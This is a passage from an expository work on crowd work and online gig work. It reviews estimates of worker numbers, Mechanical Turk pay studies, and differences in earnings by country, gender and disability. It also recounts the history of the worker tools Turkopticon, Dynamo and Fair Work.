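False answers cause similar trouble. Wessling, Huber and Netzer studied Turkers who misstated their characteristics to qualify for studies. If a young man claims to be a retired woman, his answers get the weight meant for retired women. Wessling and colleagues recommend asking people about themselves in an earlier survey, when they have nothing to gain by lying, and then inviting only those who fit. For the longer term, they propose a standing panel whose managers keep collecting such information and remove people who misrepresent themselves. The managers would also have to keep replacing members who left.

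### The worldwide estimates

The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work. The range is wide because the two figures come from different methods.

For the lower figure, researchers collected the number of registered workers on about 60 per cent of the platforms they had identified, and trained a machine-learning model to predict the rest from website traffic. They divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms a worker had joined, to avoid counting people twice, which gave 154 million registered workers. They estimated from website visits that 52 million of these were active, although the figure in the chapter's conclusion is 60 million. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany had earlier estimated, in work the World Bank cites, that there were 163 million accounts but only 14 million active workers.

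The higher figure comes from an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries. People came across it when they mistyped a web address or followed a link to a dead site. Of the 7,015 who completed it, 956 said they had done paid online tasks in the past year. The researchers weighted the answers by age, sex and education to match each country's internet users, and used web traffic to extend the results to other countries, so each of the 956 represents more than 400,000 people on average. They then added 22 million people for North America, based on older studies.

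The World Bank checked its survey against official labour force data from Vietnam, which it also used to estimate a figure for the Philippines. For people whose main work was online gigs, the survey estimates were about 20 per cent higher than the official-data figures for Vietnam and 6 per cent lower for the Philippines. With occasional workers included, the survey estimates were more than four times as high. As on Mechanical Turk, the methods give roughly similar numbers for regular workers but different numbers once occasional workers are counted.

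Casilli (2023) points out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that both figures include freelancing as well as microwork, so neither is a count of crowd workers. A web designer with a few long-term clients could be included in either. When the ILO adopted its convention, Nation Thailand reported the higher figure as the number of "app-based gig workers". Many readers would take that to mean couriers and drivers, but the World Bank's survey had asked only about tasks done entirely online.

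Estimates for data work are patchier. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, refers to "millions" of workers behind AI systems, most of them in poorer countries. For France, *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a figure of about 260,000 workers on 23 platforms. Oxford Economics (2025) values the American data annotation market at $2.7 billion to $5 billion in 2024, but estimating the number of workers from that would require knowing their pay and hours.

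Workers are also spread over many platforms. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) identified 11 major platforms in Egypt, and the workers it surveyed named at least 11 more. A count on one platform misses most of these people, while adding up the counts from all the platforms includes some of them several times. Capture–recapture could in principle solve this by treating two platforms as two catches, but *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) explains that the method needs independent sources and a reliable way to match records between them. Mechanical Turk's account numbers made matching easy within that site. Across sites, an outsider cannot tell whether an account on Appen and another on Clickworker belong to the same person, and several people may share one account.

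According to WIEGO's *What You Need to Know About the Gig Economy and Platform Workers*, which draws on the ILO's work, no accurate global estimate exists for platform workers of any kind. Labour force surveys do not yet capture them properly, and most platforms do not publish how many of their workers are active. Labour statisticians are now working on an international standard for measuring platform employment.

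## What crowd workers earn and want

Estimates of Turkers' pay varied almost as much as estimates of their number. Two groups of researchers each had records of millions of HITs. One found that the typical worker made about $2 an hour, a figure critics of the platform have often repeated. The other put average pay at nearly $7 an hour and called the lower figure an outlier.

### Two dollars an hour

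The lower figure comes from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017), which used logs from a browser plug-in that showed Turkers how much HITs paid per hour. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plug-in recorded 3.8 million HITs by 2,676 workers who had chosen to install it. It logged when they accepted each HIT and when they submitted or returned it.

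The researchers calculated each worker's hourly wage by dividing her total pay for HITs by the time she spent on them, including unpaid time on HITs she returned. The median worker made $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 4 per cent of workers averaged more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

This method overstates hourly pay by leaving out the time between HITs, when workers were often looking for the next one. It also understates pay by counting the same minute more than once if a worker had accepted several HITs together, as 61 per cent of them did at some point. To address both problems, the researchers grouped HITs into continuous sessions and counted gaps of up to a minute as work, which raised the median only to $1.99 an hour.

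Returned HITs made more difference, because they were 13 per cent of all HITs but took up 32 per cent of the recorded time. The median returned HIT lasted 28 seconds and the mean over six minutes, so some workers had probably left a HIT open and forgotten about it. Rejected HITs took up very little time. The plug-in captured the requester's decision for about 30 per cent of HITs, and requesters had rejected only 0.6 per cent of those. The wage formula does not appear to deduct pay for rejected work, but at that rate the deduction would hardly change the hourly wage.

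Hara and colleagues, including Kristy Milland, who was affiliated with the workers' forum Turker Nation, concluded that Turkers were underpaid. The study's main weakness is that workers chose whether to take part. As the researchers acknowledge, experienced Turkers with their own scripts had little use for the study's plug-in, so the study may have missed many of the best-paid workers.

### Nearly seven dollars an hour

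The higher figure comes from Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*. They disclose that they all worked for CloudResearch (formerly TurkPrime) and that Prime Research Solutions paid their salaries. CloudResearch would have lost business if academics had decided that Mechanical Turk was unethical.

The researchers took the pay figures from their company's records of more than 26 million completed assignments. Average pay rose from $5.48 an hour in the second half of 2015 to $6.85 by the end of 2019. They calculated hourly pay from the amount the requester offered and the time between the start and end of each HIT. This leaves out time spent searching for HITs or working on ones that workers returned, and it treats rejected work as paid. The article gives no median or spread for these wages.

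Moss and colleagues also ran two surveys, which are the more original part of their work. From the company's records, they listed 43,274 Americans who had recently done at least one HIT, sorted them into four bands by experience, and invited people at random from each band. The first survey, in December 2019, had 2,026 respondents, and the second, in March 2020, had 2,068. In the first, 11 per cent of the least experienced workers they invited replied, compared with 57 per cent of the most experienced. Filling each band separately kept the busiest workers from dominating the sample, but it still missed people who had already given up turking, some of them perhaps because of the pay.

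The first survey asked how much people could earn per hour on Mechanical Turk, not how much respondents themselves earned. The median answer was $6.48 and the mean $10.41. Sixty-five per cent thought they were underpaid, while 43 per cent of Americans in a Gallup poll said the same about their jobs. Yet about 60 per cent were at least somewhat satisfied with what they earned, and 90 per cent were satisfied with the level of stress. Sixteen per cent described their finances as poor, about the same as in the general population. Moss and colleagues concluded that critics had exaggerated how badly Turkers were treated, though they accepted that pay should improve.

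### How the averaging changes the answer

Suppose nine people each work for one hour at $2 and a tenth person works for 31 hours at $12 an hour. The median worker earns $2 an hour, but together the ten earn $390 in 40 hours, an average of $9.75 an hour. Both figures are correct. The median reflects what most of the workers earn, and the average is higher because one person did most of the work.

The plug-in's records can produce an even wider range of averages:

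| What is averaged | Median per hour | Mean per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| HITs, including returned ones | $2.54 | $5.66 |
| Requesters, for submitted HITs only | $4.57 | $11.58 |

The average requester paid well above the minimum wage, but some low-paying requesters posted very large numbers of HITs. In the last row, a requester who posted one well-paid survey counts as much as one who posted hundreds of thousands of transcription tasks.

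Unlike in the example of the ten imaginary workers, counting hours instead of people does not raise the plug-in's figure. The average worker in the sample earned $95.96 in 54 hours, or $1.78 an hour. Removing the double-counted time and adding the short gaps between HITs brings this to about $2.50. The people who worked the longest hours evidently did not earn enough to raise the average much.

Averaging over HITs does raise the figure, because it gives each HIT's hourly rate the same weight, however long the HIT takes. Suppose a Turker does one HIT that pays 5 cents and takes ten seconds, and another that pays 10 cents and takes ten minutes. The first pays $18 an hour and the second 60 cents, which average $9.30. But she has made 15 cents in just over ten minutes, or about 89 cents an hour.

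In *The Gender Wage Gap on an Online Labour Market* (2020), Adams later used the same plug-in's records to study men's and women's pay, leaving out workers known to live outside the United States and Britain. Among workers whose sex she could infer from their names, the mean hourly rate across HITs was $6.97, very close to the CloudResearch figure. But the average HIT in that group paid 10.5 cents and took 2.1 minutes, which is about $3 an hour. Moss and colleagues also calculated an hourly rate for each HIT, and if they then averaged those rates, their figure also overstates hourly pay.

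They defend the mean on the grounds that a median hides rare but well-paid HITs. If a worker does nine HITs for $1 each and one for $20, her median HIT pays $1, although she averages $2.90 per HIT. This is a fair objection to a median across HITs, but it does not apply to the $1.77, which is a median across workers, because each worker's rate already includes everything she earned.

The two groups also studied different work. CloudResearch's customers were mostly academics running studies. In the plug-in's records, surveys paid a median of $4.88 an hour, compared with $1.24 for transcribing data and $1.13 for transcribing images. Someone who mostly answered surveys could have earned much more than someone who mostly did transcription.

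Total pay divided by total time matters most to a Turker trying to pay rent. On that basis, a typical worker probably made between $2 and $4 an hour in the years these studies cover. Toxtli and colleagues found a median of $2.83 an hour after counting unpaid time. CloudResearch's figure is more useful to an academic who wants to know what surveys like hers usually paid, but it covers only the time spent answering.

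### Americans and Indians

The workforce changed while researchers were studying its pay. *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) combined two earlier surveys by Ipeirotis with four new ones. The share of respondents living in India rose from 5 per cent in November 2008 to 36 per cent a year later. About two-thirds of the Americans were women and about two-thirds of the Indians were men, and the Indians were on average several years younger. The share of all respondents with a household income below $10,000 a year rose to nearly a third, mostly because more Indians had joined.

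Part of the rise in the Indian share may come from the method, since Ipeirotis paid respondents one cent and Ross and colleagues paid ten. Surveys from the same few months also disagreed. *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* gives figures for February 2010 of 46 per cent Indian and 39 per cent American, while *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010), published that March, gives about 40 per cent Indian and 50 per cent American. The shift was real but did not last, judging by the much lower Indian share that Difallah and colleagues later found.

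In November 2009, Indian workers reported earning an average of $1.58 an hour, compared with $2.30 for Americans. Ross and colleagues suspected that requesters often closed the best-paid HITs to people outside the United States. *Worker demographics and earnings on amazon mechanical turk* (Hara, Milland and colleagues, 2019) matched work logs to a survey and found averages of $1.41 in India and $3.01 in the United States. The inclusion of Indian workers in the plug-in study therefore explains only a little of the gap between its figure and CloudResearch's.

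Indian workers were also more likely to need the money. Around 27 per cent of them told Ross and colleagues that they sometimes or always relied on Mechanical Turk to make ends meet, about twice the American share. An interface change that took ten minutes a day from every worker would have hurt more people in India, even though the lost time was worth fewer dollars there.

### Women, parents and interruptions

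In the records Adams analysed, women earned about 20 per cent less per hour than men, even though requesters could not see whether a worker was a man or a woman and paid everyone the same amount for the same HIT. Women chose similar HITs to men and had completed about as many, but they took longer over them. They also worked more hours, so they earned about as much per month as men.

About half the gap came from how women's work was spread over the day. Workers got faster when they did many HITs in a row, but women took longer breaks between HITs and did fewer at a sitting. Among the 711 workers who answered a follow-up survey, the gap appeared only among those with children and was widest for women with a child under five. Mothers were more likely to say they had abandoned a HIT because they had to look after someone.

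Litman, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *The persistence of pay inequality*, found a smaller gap of 10.5 per cent among 22,271 workers in CloudResearch's records. Unlike Adams, they found that women tended to pick HITs with lower advertised hourly pay, which accounted for 14 cents of the 60-cent difference. They counted only HITs that a worker had finished and a requester had paid for, so their measure would miss the time a mother lost if she had to abandon a HIT after eight minutes.

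### Workers with disabilities

Moss and colleagues dispute press reports, which often describe Turkers as people who can't work elsewhere because of illness or disability. About 14 per cent of their respondents said that physical or mental health made it hard to work elsewhere, and they compare this with the 26 per cent of Americans who have a disability. But many people with a disability have no trouble holding an ordinary job, so the two figures aren't comparable, and the 14 per cent could still be higher than the equivalent share of the general population.

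For *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) asked 1,097 American workers whether they had a disability, and 181 (16.5 per cent) said they did. Anxiety and depression were the most common conditions, followed by back and neck problems. Forty per cent of the 181 had trouble finishing HITs in the time allowed more often than "sometimes". Workers with disabilities also had more trouble than other workers finding HITs they could do, and needed another person's help more often.

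Sixty-eight per cent of them said Mechanical Turk was their full-time income, yet at most 22 per cent made more than $200 a week. Either many were living on very little, or they took "full-time income" to mean something else. They tended to aim for less money than other workers, although more of them were in both the lowest and the highest earnings groups. Workers chose whether to take this survey, so it is better evidence of workers' difficulties than of how many depended on the site.

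### Can high earners' methods be taught?

Experience alone did not guarantee good pay. Among the 111 workers in the plug-in study who averaged more than the minimum wage, the median number of HITs was only 12. Some had presumably found one good survey and stopped. Others had done tens of thousands of HITs, and skill more likely explains their pay.

Savage, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Becoming the Super Turker*, tried to find out what such people knew. They surveyed workers who had done more than 10,000 HITs and earned more than the minimum wage, and kept 68 responses. Eighty-eight per cent of these workers used tools that showed requesters' reputations. From their answers, the researchers derived a simple rule:

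1. Work for requesters whose pay on TurkerView is above $8.29 an hour.
2. If TurkerView has no figure, look for a fairness score above 3.69 out of 5 on Turkopticon.
3. If neither site has a score, take only HITs that pay more than 23 cents.

They then recruited 100 novices, who had each done fewer than 500 HITs, and randomly assigned half to learn the rule. Everyone worked as usual for six days. For the next six, the taught group was supposed to follow the rule and earned a 10-cent bonus each time they did. The researchers left these bonuses out of the wage figures.

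HITs that met the rule paid a median of $4.12 an hour, including the time spent finding them, compared with $2.13 for the rest. But the taught novices' median pay fell from $2.16 an hour to $1.93 while their mean rose from $1.95 to $2.20, and the overall change was not statistically significant. The other group's median fell from $1.55 to $1.19. Savage and colleagues think there was less work available that week and that the rule protected those who followed it.

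The evidence for this is weak, because few of the 100 novices were in the final comparison. Fifty-one had removed the tracking software before the second stage. The researchers also excluded taught workers who did not follow the rule and untaught workers who already followed it. This left 21 in one group and 11 in the other, and the groups were no longer random. Workers who followed the rule may simply have been more persistent, or may have qualified for better HITs.

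A worker also needed to reach a good HIT before others did, and scripts helped with this. Rechkemmer and Yin cite a survey by Kaplan and colleagues in which scripts and browser extensions were common, especially among high earners. The survey does not show how much scripts raised earnings, since people who took turking seriously were probably more likely both to install them and to earn more. The plug-in did not record scripts.

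Even if the rule works for one novice, it might not work for all of them, because teaching it would not create more HITs that paid $8.29 an hour. If every novice learned to look for these HITs, they would compete for the same ones, and those with the fastest scripts would probably win. Lessons could raise everyone's pay only if enough workers avoided bad requesters to force those requesters to pay more, and Dube and colleagues' estimates suggest that such requesters lost few workers.

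### Spare-time money and rent money

In the CloudResearch survey, 56 per cent of American respondents described turking as paid leisure, 37 per cent as part-time work and 7.5 per cent as full-time work. About 69 per cent spent their earnings on things they could do without, and 20 per cent on essentials. Even among those who had done more than 5,000 HITs, no more than a fifth called it full-time work.

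Interview studies describe more hardship. Williamson, in *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, writes that many people work long hours for very low wages and rely on the income for basic needs. Moss and colleagues object that she spoke to 49 people who had volunteered. But the two accounts differ less than they seem to. If a fifth of the 43,274 people on the CloudResearch list pay for essentials this way, that would be more than 8,000 Americans, a minority of Turkers but still a large number of people.

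The surveys also asked different questions about motives, so their results can seem to disagree. *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* reports that in February 2009, 91 per cent of respondents said they did HITs for money and only 42 per cent to pass the time. A decade later, Moss and colleagues asked why people might prefer turking to a more traditional job, and the top reasons were working from home (95 per cent) and flexible hours (91 per cent). A parent might turk because she needs money, and prefer it to a shop job because she can do it while her child naps.

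They also asked how much another job would have to pay for people to give up Mechanical Turk. The median was $20 an hour, about three times what they thought a Turker could earn. Moss and colleagues take this as a sign of how much workers valued flexibility, and it probably is in part. But the job was hypothetical, and a person who already works full time may want a lot of money to spend her evenings working for a second boss.

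### A longer time limit

Designers have to decide what to do for workers who want such different things. Time limits are a good example, because Turkers had complained about them since at least 2010 and any requester could change them.

Suppose a HIT pays $1 and has a ten-minute limit. A worker who finishes in five minutes earns at a rate of $12 an hour. A worker with arthritis in her hands needs 15 minutes, so she runs out of time and gets nothing. If the requester raises the limit to an hour, she gets the dollar, which is $4 an hour. Her pay is still low, but she no longer works for nothing. The longer limit also helps a parent who has to leave the computer for ten minutes.

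A longer time limit can leave other workers with fewer HITs. The clock started when a Turker accepted a HIT, and she could accept several before doing any of them. Suppose ten fast workers with scripts find a batch of 600 HITs that take a minute each. With a five-minute limit, each can hold about five HITs and still finish in time, so together they hold 50. With an hour, each can hold 60, and together they can take the whole batch. A newcomer who arrives two minutes later finds nothing. The slow worker whom the longer limit was meant to help may also find nothing, which would leave her worse off. The requester also has to wait longer to get back any HIT that someone accepts and forgets.

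A better design would start the time limit when a worker opened a HIT and cap how many unopened HITs she could hold. The slow worker and the parent would keep their extra time, and fast workers could not take all the available HITs. The fast workers would lose some income, which some may have been using to pay rent. A low cap might also hurt disabled workers who saved up HITs so they could rest between them. Only Amazon could have made this change, because requesters controlled the length of the limit but not how the queue worked. None of these studies tested a change in time limits, so the sizes of the gains and losses are unknown.

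### Where workers disagreed and where they did not

Workers would also disagree about a minimum price per HIT, partly because some would accept less than others and partly because a HIT's price is a poor guide to its hourly pay. In the plug-in's records, higher-priced HITs tended to pay more per hour, but price explained only 18 per cent of the variation in hourly pay. A floor of 23 cents would ban a five-cent HIT that takes five seconds and pays $36 an hour, while allowing a 50-cent HIT that takes 20 minutes and pays $1.50 an hour. One of the high earners surveyed by Savage and colleagues objected to their rule for this reason, saying it might cause people to miss "an excellent, one click batch". Requesters could get round the floor by bundling ten small questions into one HIT, but then a single rejection would cost the worker her pay for all ten.

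Workers' complaints about how requesters treated them were much more widely shared. High earners cared about fair treatment at least as much as pay. Of these workers, 78 per cent rated Turkopticon's fairness score, which covers rejections, as very or extremely important, compared with 72 per cent for its pay score. In the second CloudResearch survey, the median worker said requesters rejected 1 per cent of her HITs, and respondents on average thought about a third of their rejections were unfair. So unfair rejections were rare by these figures, and most respondents said most requesters treated them fairly. Workers still had reason to fear unfair rejections, because rejections lower a worker's approval rate.

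Workers also often complained about broken or unclear HITs. These may have wasted far more of workers' time than rejection did, since nearly a third of the hours the plug-in recorded went to HITs that workers returned. Hara and colleagues could not see why workers returned them, and some workers had surely just lost interest. One Turker had wanted a button for returning a HIT as defective, which would have helped to show how many returns were due to faulty HITs. It would also have warned the next worker if Amazon had shown her the reports. Only requesters who posted broken HITs and did not fix them had much to lose from that.

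## What tools built with workers have achieved

From January 2009, Turkers could warn one another about broken HITs on Turkopticon, a review site that Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built as graduate students. It lasted longer than two later tools that researchers built for the same market. Dynamo, launched in 2014, helped Turkers campaign together, and Fair Work, launched in 2019, helped requesters pay a minimum wage.

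### From a bill of rights to a rating form

Turkopticon grew out of the 2008 HIT that asked Turkers what a workers' bill of rights should contain. Irani and Silberman report that 35 of the 67 respondents said requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Fourteen mentioned fair pay in general terms, but only seven asked for a minimum wage or a minimum price per HIT. The question was open-ended, so respondents wrote what came to mind, and many more might have backed a minimum wage if asked about it directly.

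Respondents disagreed about remedies. Several wanted a union, while several others said without prompting that they did not. Some wanted a place to complain in public without censorship, and others wanted lasting relationships with the largest requesters. Irani and Silberman (2014), in *From Critical Design to Critical Infrastructure*, list eight complaints that kept coming up:

- not knowing whether payment would come
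- rejections that seemed arbitrary and that nobody had to justify
- fraudulent tasks
- time limits that were too short
- long waits for payment
- requesters and Amazon staff who did not answer messages
- bearing the cost of requesters' mistakes
- low pay

Two students built a review site that helped workers find out which requesters to avoid, though the students could not lengthen time limits or make requesters pay. Reviewers scored a requester from 1 to 5 on communicativity (whether it answered messages), generosity (pay for the time a HIT took), fairness (in approving and rejecting work) and promptness (of approval and payment). The site showed the four averages separately, so a worker who did not mind waiting for her money could ignore promptness. Reviewers also had to write a comment, which helped others decide whether to believe the scores.

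Workers could see the ratings without leaving Amazon's site. A browser extension found each requester's account number in the page's code and put a small button beside the requester's name. When a worker moved her mouse over the button, the requester's four average ratings appeared.

The review site's first reviews came from a requester, Dolores Labs, a start-up later called CrowdFlower. It posted a HIT that listed prominent requesters and paid Turkers for about 300 reviews. Silberman and Irani recall that its co-founder, Lukas Biewald, expected ratings to reward requesters who behaved well and considered his own company one of them. By 2016 CrowdFlower had more low ratings than any other requester on the site.

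By January 2016, 56,000 people had opened accounts and posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. About 35,000 used the browser extension, but only about 1,000 workers posted reviews in an average month. They posted 5,000 reviews in total. Most posted only one, while one or two people posted more than 100. The ratings that thousands of Turkers relied on therefore came disproportionately from a few enthusiasts.

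### Arguments over the ratings

The form had no definition of "generous." A job that paid $2 an hour might seem generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in the United States, but both scores went into the same average. In late 2013 a Turker complained on Reddit that "incompetent users" were ruining the ratings, and that some of them thought a dollar for an hour's work deserved five out of five.

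In 2015 the Turkopticon community drafted a new form that replaced most of the opinion questions with factual ones. Workers would report what the HIT paid, how long it took, how many days the requester took to decide, and whether the requester rejected the work. From these answers, the site could have calculated an hourly wage and a rejection rate. The form was still a draft in January 2016. Amazon already had every requester's exact rejection rate, and at least one worker had asked Amazon staff to publish these rates, but the company did not show workers anything similar until later.

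Some reviewers used the site to attack people. One graduate student had used Amazon's "block" feature, apparently to stop anyone from taking his survey twice. He probably did not know that a blocked worker could get an email warning that further blocks might lead to suspension. One reviewer wrote that the student would get people's accounts suspended. Another published the student's account details on other websites, pointed readers to his Facebook page and urged them to report him to PayPal. The student received threatening messages, sometimes dozens a day, and exchanged emails with Silberman and Irani for about a month before they censored the comment.

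Silberman and Irani also heard from requesters whom workers had threatened with bad reviews unless they paid for work that both sides knew was poor. Sometimes the threat succeeded. Requesters cheated too, by reviewing themselves. This was easy because anyone could open an account, and Turkopticon could not check whether a reviewer had worked for the requester or was a Turker at all.

The site ran without moderation for two years before Irani and Silberman invited its most prolific reviewers to become moderators. Any user could flag a review, but it disappeared only if a moderator also flagged it. Irani and Silberman decided against letting all users vote, because a requester could have opened extra accounts or paid Turkers to vote down its negative reviews. Moderators had to judge a suspicious review from the writer's email address, past reviews and answers to moderators' questions. A requester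 with an unfair review was thus in a similar position to a Turker with an unfair rejection, except that the requester had someone to write to.

### What a bad rating cost a requester

In the summer of 2014, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov of the University of Minnesota tested whether reviews on Turkopticon affected requesters (*Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, 2020). They created 36 requester accounts with ordinary male names and gave 12 of them good reviews, 12 bad reviews and 12 none. Each reviewed account got between eight and 12 reviews, copied from real ones. The researchers then posted the same kind of HIT from the accounts in turn, an hour at a time, always with more HITs than workers could finish.

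Requesters with good ratings recruited workers about 50 per cent faster than those with no ratings and twice as fast as those with bad ones. Benson and colleagues calculate that a badly rated requester would have had to pay almost three times as much to recruit as fast as a well-rated one. That figure relies on an older estimate of how strongly Turkers responded to pay. If they responded as weakly as Dube and colleagues found, hardly any realistic raise would have made up for a bad rating. Turkers seem to have reacted much more readily to warnings from other Turkers than to differences in pay.

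In the same figures, an unrated account recruited workers about a third faster than a badly rated one, so a requester with bad ratings could gain by switching to a new account.

In a second experiment, Benson and colleagues checked whether the ratings were accurate. One research assistant picked HITs at random from requesters with good, bad or no ratings. Another did the HITs without knowing the requesters' ratings, so that the ratings could not affect the assistant's effort. Well-rated and badly rated requesters promised the same pay per HIT on average, but the well-rated ones paid 40 per cent more per hour because their HITs took less time and they rejected work less often.

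To explain how ratings might also improve requesters' behaviour, the researchers built a simple model. Once a requester has a piece of work worth *y* to it, it can pay the promised wage *w* or keep the money. A share *p* of workers know every requester's record from a rating site. Each of the others knows this requester's record with probability *v*, which is higher for large, familiar requesters. The model assumes that workers accept a task only if they know that the requester pays, so an honest requester attracts a share *p + v − pv* of them and a cheat attracts nobody in future. If a cent in the next period is worth *δ* cents to the requester now, it does better to keep paying when:

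(p + v − pv) × (y − w) / (1 − δ) ≥ y

Suppose a little-known requester has promised 6 cents for a label that is worth 10 cents to it, and that *v* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.9. Without a rating site, the left side is 4 cents, so the requester gains more by keeping the 10-cent label and not paying. If 55 per cent of workers use the site, the share that Benson and colleagues estimate used Turkopticon, the left side rises to about 24 cents and the requester gains more by paying.

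They did not test whether requesters became more honest, but they did look at what happened when Turkopticon's servers crashed. Well-rated requesters who had posted little work saw a sharp drop in workers, presumably because workers could no longer see their good ratings. Well-rated requesters who had posted a lot gained workers, who probably turned to requesters they recognised. Badly rated requesters were largely unaffected, which suggests that the people working for them had not been using Turkopticon.

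Turkopticon therefore helped its users, and it helped small, honest requesters compete with large ones. Bad requesters recruited more slowly, but they could still rely on Turkers who had never heard of the site, many of whom were probably new. Those workers may even have been worse off if Turkopticon's users took more of the good HITs. The evidence that Turkopticon changed requesters' behaviour is anecdotal. Some requesters told Silberman and Irani that they thought about possible reviews when they posted HITs and judged the results, and one said a bad reputation made it practically impossible to attract good workers.

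### Dynamo

The experiment had put some 200 to 300 misleading reviews into a database that Turkers used to protect their income. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Research Roundup Strikes Back*, Turkers worked out that the invented requesters had the same creator and exposed them on Reddit. *We Are Dynamo*, by Salehi, Irani and colleagues, describes what must be the same episode, though it does not name the study. Turkers spent several days tracking down the researcher. They were dismayed that a university ethics board had approved the work, and some proposed writing guidelines to teach such boards and academic requesters how to treat Turkers.

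Dynamo opened a few weeks later and gave them somewhere to do it. Its designers, most of them at Stanford University, had spent more than a year on the forums and talked to over 100 Turkers. Two Turkers, Kristy Milland and one who went by Clickhappier, co-wrote the paper. The team had found that Turkers could organise small things well, such as a collection for a family at Christmas, but struggled with anything that required agreement. This was partly because members of different forums distrusted one another and people feared that Amazon would suspend them as agitators.

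To join, a Turker did a paid HIT, open only to workers with more than 100 approved HITs, and received a registration code that worked once. This kept out most people who were not Turkers without recording which worker had which account. Amazon could presumably still see who had taken the HIT, but not what they wrote afterwards. Members got a random screen name made of an adjective and an animal, such as "light_dragonfly", and could generate new ones until they found one they liked. The names also hid which forum a person came from, which made arguments between members of different forums less likely.

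A member could pitch an idea in up to 140 characters, and other members voted for or against it. An idea with at least 25 votes in favour, and more for than against, became a campaign with its own discussion thread. In the first six months, 470 Turkers registered and proposed 22 ideas, including a worker-run alternative to Amazon's Masters label and a worker-run platform to replace Mechanical Turk. Two ideas became campaigns. One asked Turkers to write to Jeff Bezos, and the other produced the guidelines.

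The 23-page *Guidelines for Academic Requesters* covered fair pay, workers' privacy and how to behave towards Turkers' communities. Members wrote the guidelines together on a wiki, took comments for a week and then asked people to sign. Within months, 171 Turkers and 45 researchers had signed. At least one academic survey then cited the guidelines on its last page, which delighted the Turker who noticed. Salehi and colleagues did not measure whether the researchers who signed paid more or rejected less work. Researchers who sign such a document are also likely to have been treating workers decently already.

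### Stalling and friction

Both campaigns nearly failed, and Salehi and colleagues use them to describe two ways online campaigns break down. One is stalling, or losing momentum. Campaigns usually stalled when the next step was unclear or too much work for one person. Members who saw no progress then became less willing to give their time, which prolonged the stall. The guidelines sat half-finished for weeks, with notes marking what remained to be done, until one Turker spent 20 hours completing a draft.

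Friction is criticism or hostility that drains people's will to continue. It often came from someone who had been quiet until then. The guidelines advised requesters on HITs that asked workers to download software. One Turker objected late in the process that Amazon's rules forbade such HITs, then criticised the whole document. Other critics threatened to withdraw their own support and their forum's.

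Each problem could cause the other. Members held back because they feared criticism, so the campaign stalled. If somebody then took a decision to get it moving, others objected to the decision. Salehi and colleagues describe four remedies:

- **Debates with deadlines.** The team proposed a date by which the two sides in the software dispute should agree, which gave them a reason to compromise.
- **Act and undo.** When nobody had written the section on what to do about violations, the team drafted it and offered to reverse the change. The draft started a heated argument, but the argument produced a section that Turkers could accept.
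- **Producing hope.** The team arranged for an academic blog to publish the guidelines, so members had something definite to work towards.
- **Reflect and propose.** The team restated a critic's complaint in neutral words and suggested a specific change that people could accept or refuse.

None of this could be automated. Somebody had to read every quarrel, know the people in it and decide when to step in, and members had to trust that person to be fair. On Dynamo the researchers did most of this work, and one of them was in contact with Turkers online for weeks at a time. Salehi and colleagues accept that such labour does not scale. They also ran no campaigns without the remedies for comparison, and they were judging their own work. Deadlines and tact plausibly helped, but the guidelines may also have succeeded because of anger over the fake reviews, or because of the Turker who gave up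 20 hours.

Amazon seems to have made it impossible for Dynamo, a campaigning site for workers, to admit new members safely. In November 2015 Ali Alkhatib, one of Dynamo's designers, told Silberman and Irani that Amazon had disabled the technique the site used to verify workers. Turnover in the workforce was so high that Dynamo could not last long on its existing members. Turkopticon's users had hoped to adopt the same technique to keep out requesters who reviewed themselves, so they lost that chance too. It is not clear why Amazon disabled the technique or when Dynamo's last members left.

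### Fair Work

Dynamo's guidelines asked requesters to pay fairly, but a requester who wanted to do so still had to know how long a HIT took. Requesters often guessed badly. Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein (2019), in *Fair Work*, offered to do the calculation for them. In a survey of 101 workers that Whiting and colleagues presented with the tool, underpayment and unfair rejection were the most common frustrations. Fair Work addressed the first of them in four steps:

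1. The requester added one line of code to the HIT.
2. The code asked workers how long the HIT had taken them.
3. The system combined their answers into an estimate.
4. If the reward came to less than the minimum wage at that pace, the system paid workers the difference as a bonus.

A HIT that paid 10 cents and took a minute would pay $6 an hour. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a minute of work is worth about 12.1 cents, so each worker would get a bonus of roughly 2.1 cents.

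Workers had a reason to exaggerate, since longer times meant larger bonuses. But Whiting and colleagues found that workers' reports were close to the times the researchers observed, and that the system estimated the right payment more accurately than requesters did. Combining several workers' reports also limited what one dishonest worker could gain. The reports might not have stayed honest if thousands of Turkers had depended on the bonuses and discussed them on the forums.

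Using a single time estimate per HIT also did little for slow workers. Someone who needed twice the typical time because of a disability would still have earned about half the minimum wage after the bonus. The system paid workers only for the time a HIT took, not the time they spent searching for work, which Toxtli and colleagues had measured.

Fair Work was the least worker-centred of the three tools. Workers supplied the times, but requesters decided whether to install it and paid for the bonuses. It was useful because some requesters did not know how little their HITs paid per hour, and it removed that excuse. A requester who knew that its HITs paid $2 an hour and was content with that had no reason to add the line of code.

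### Turkopticon under its workers

By 2019 Turkopticon was ten years old and its volunteers were worn out. Maintaining it had taken far more work than building it. Irani and Silberman had rewritten the extension when Firefox changed its security rules, lost days to upgrades on the university's servers and answered users' emails for years. By 2013 they were already worried that protecting workers was helping to make Mechanical Turk respectable. Amazon still had not fixed the problems that reviewers kept reporting. Irani writes in a 2025 history of the project that she was tired of Amazon exploiting her efforts "to maintain a harmful system".

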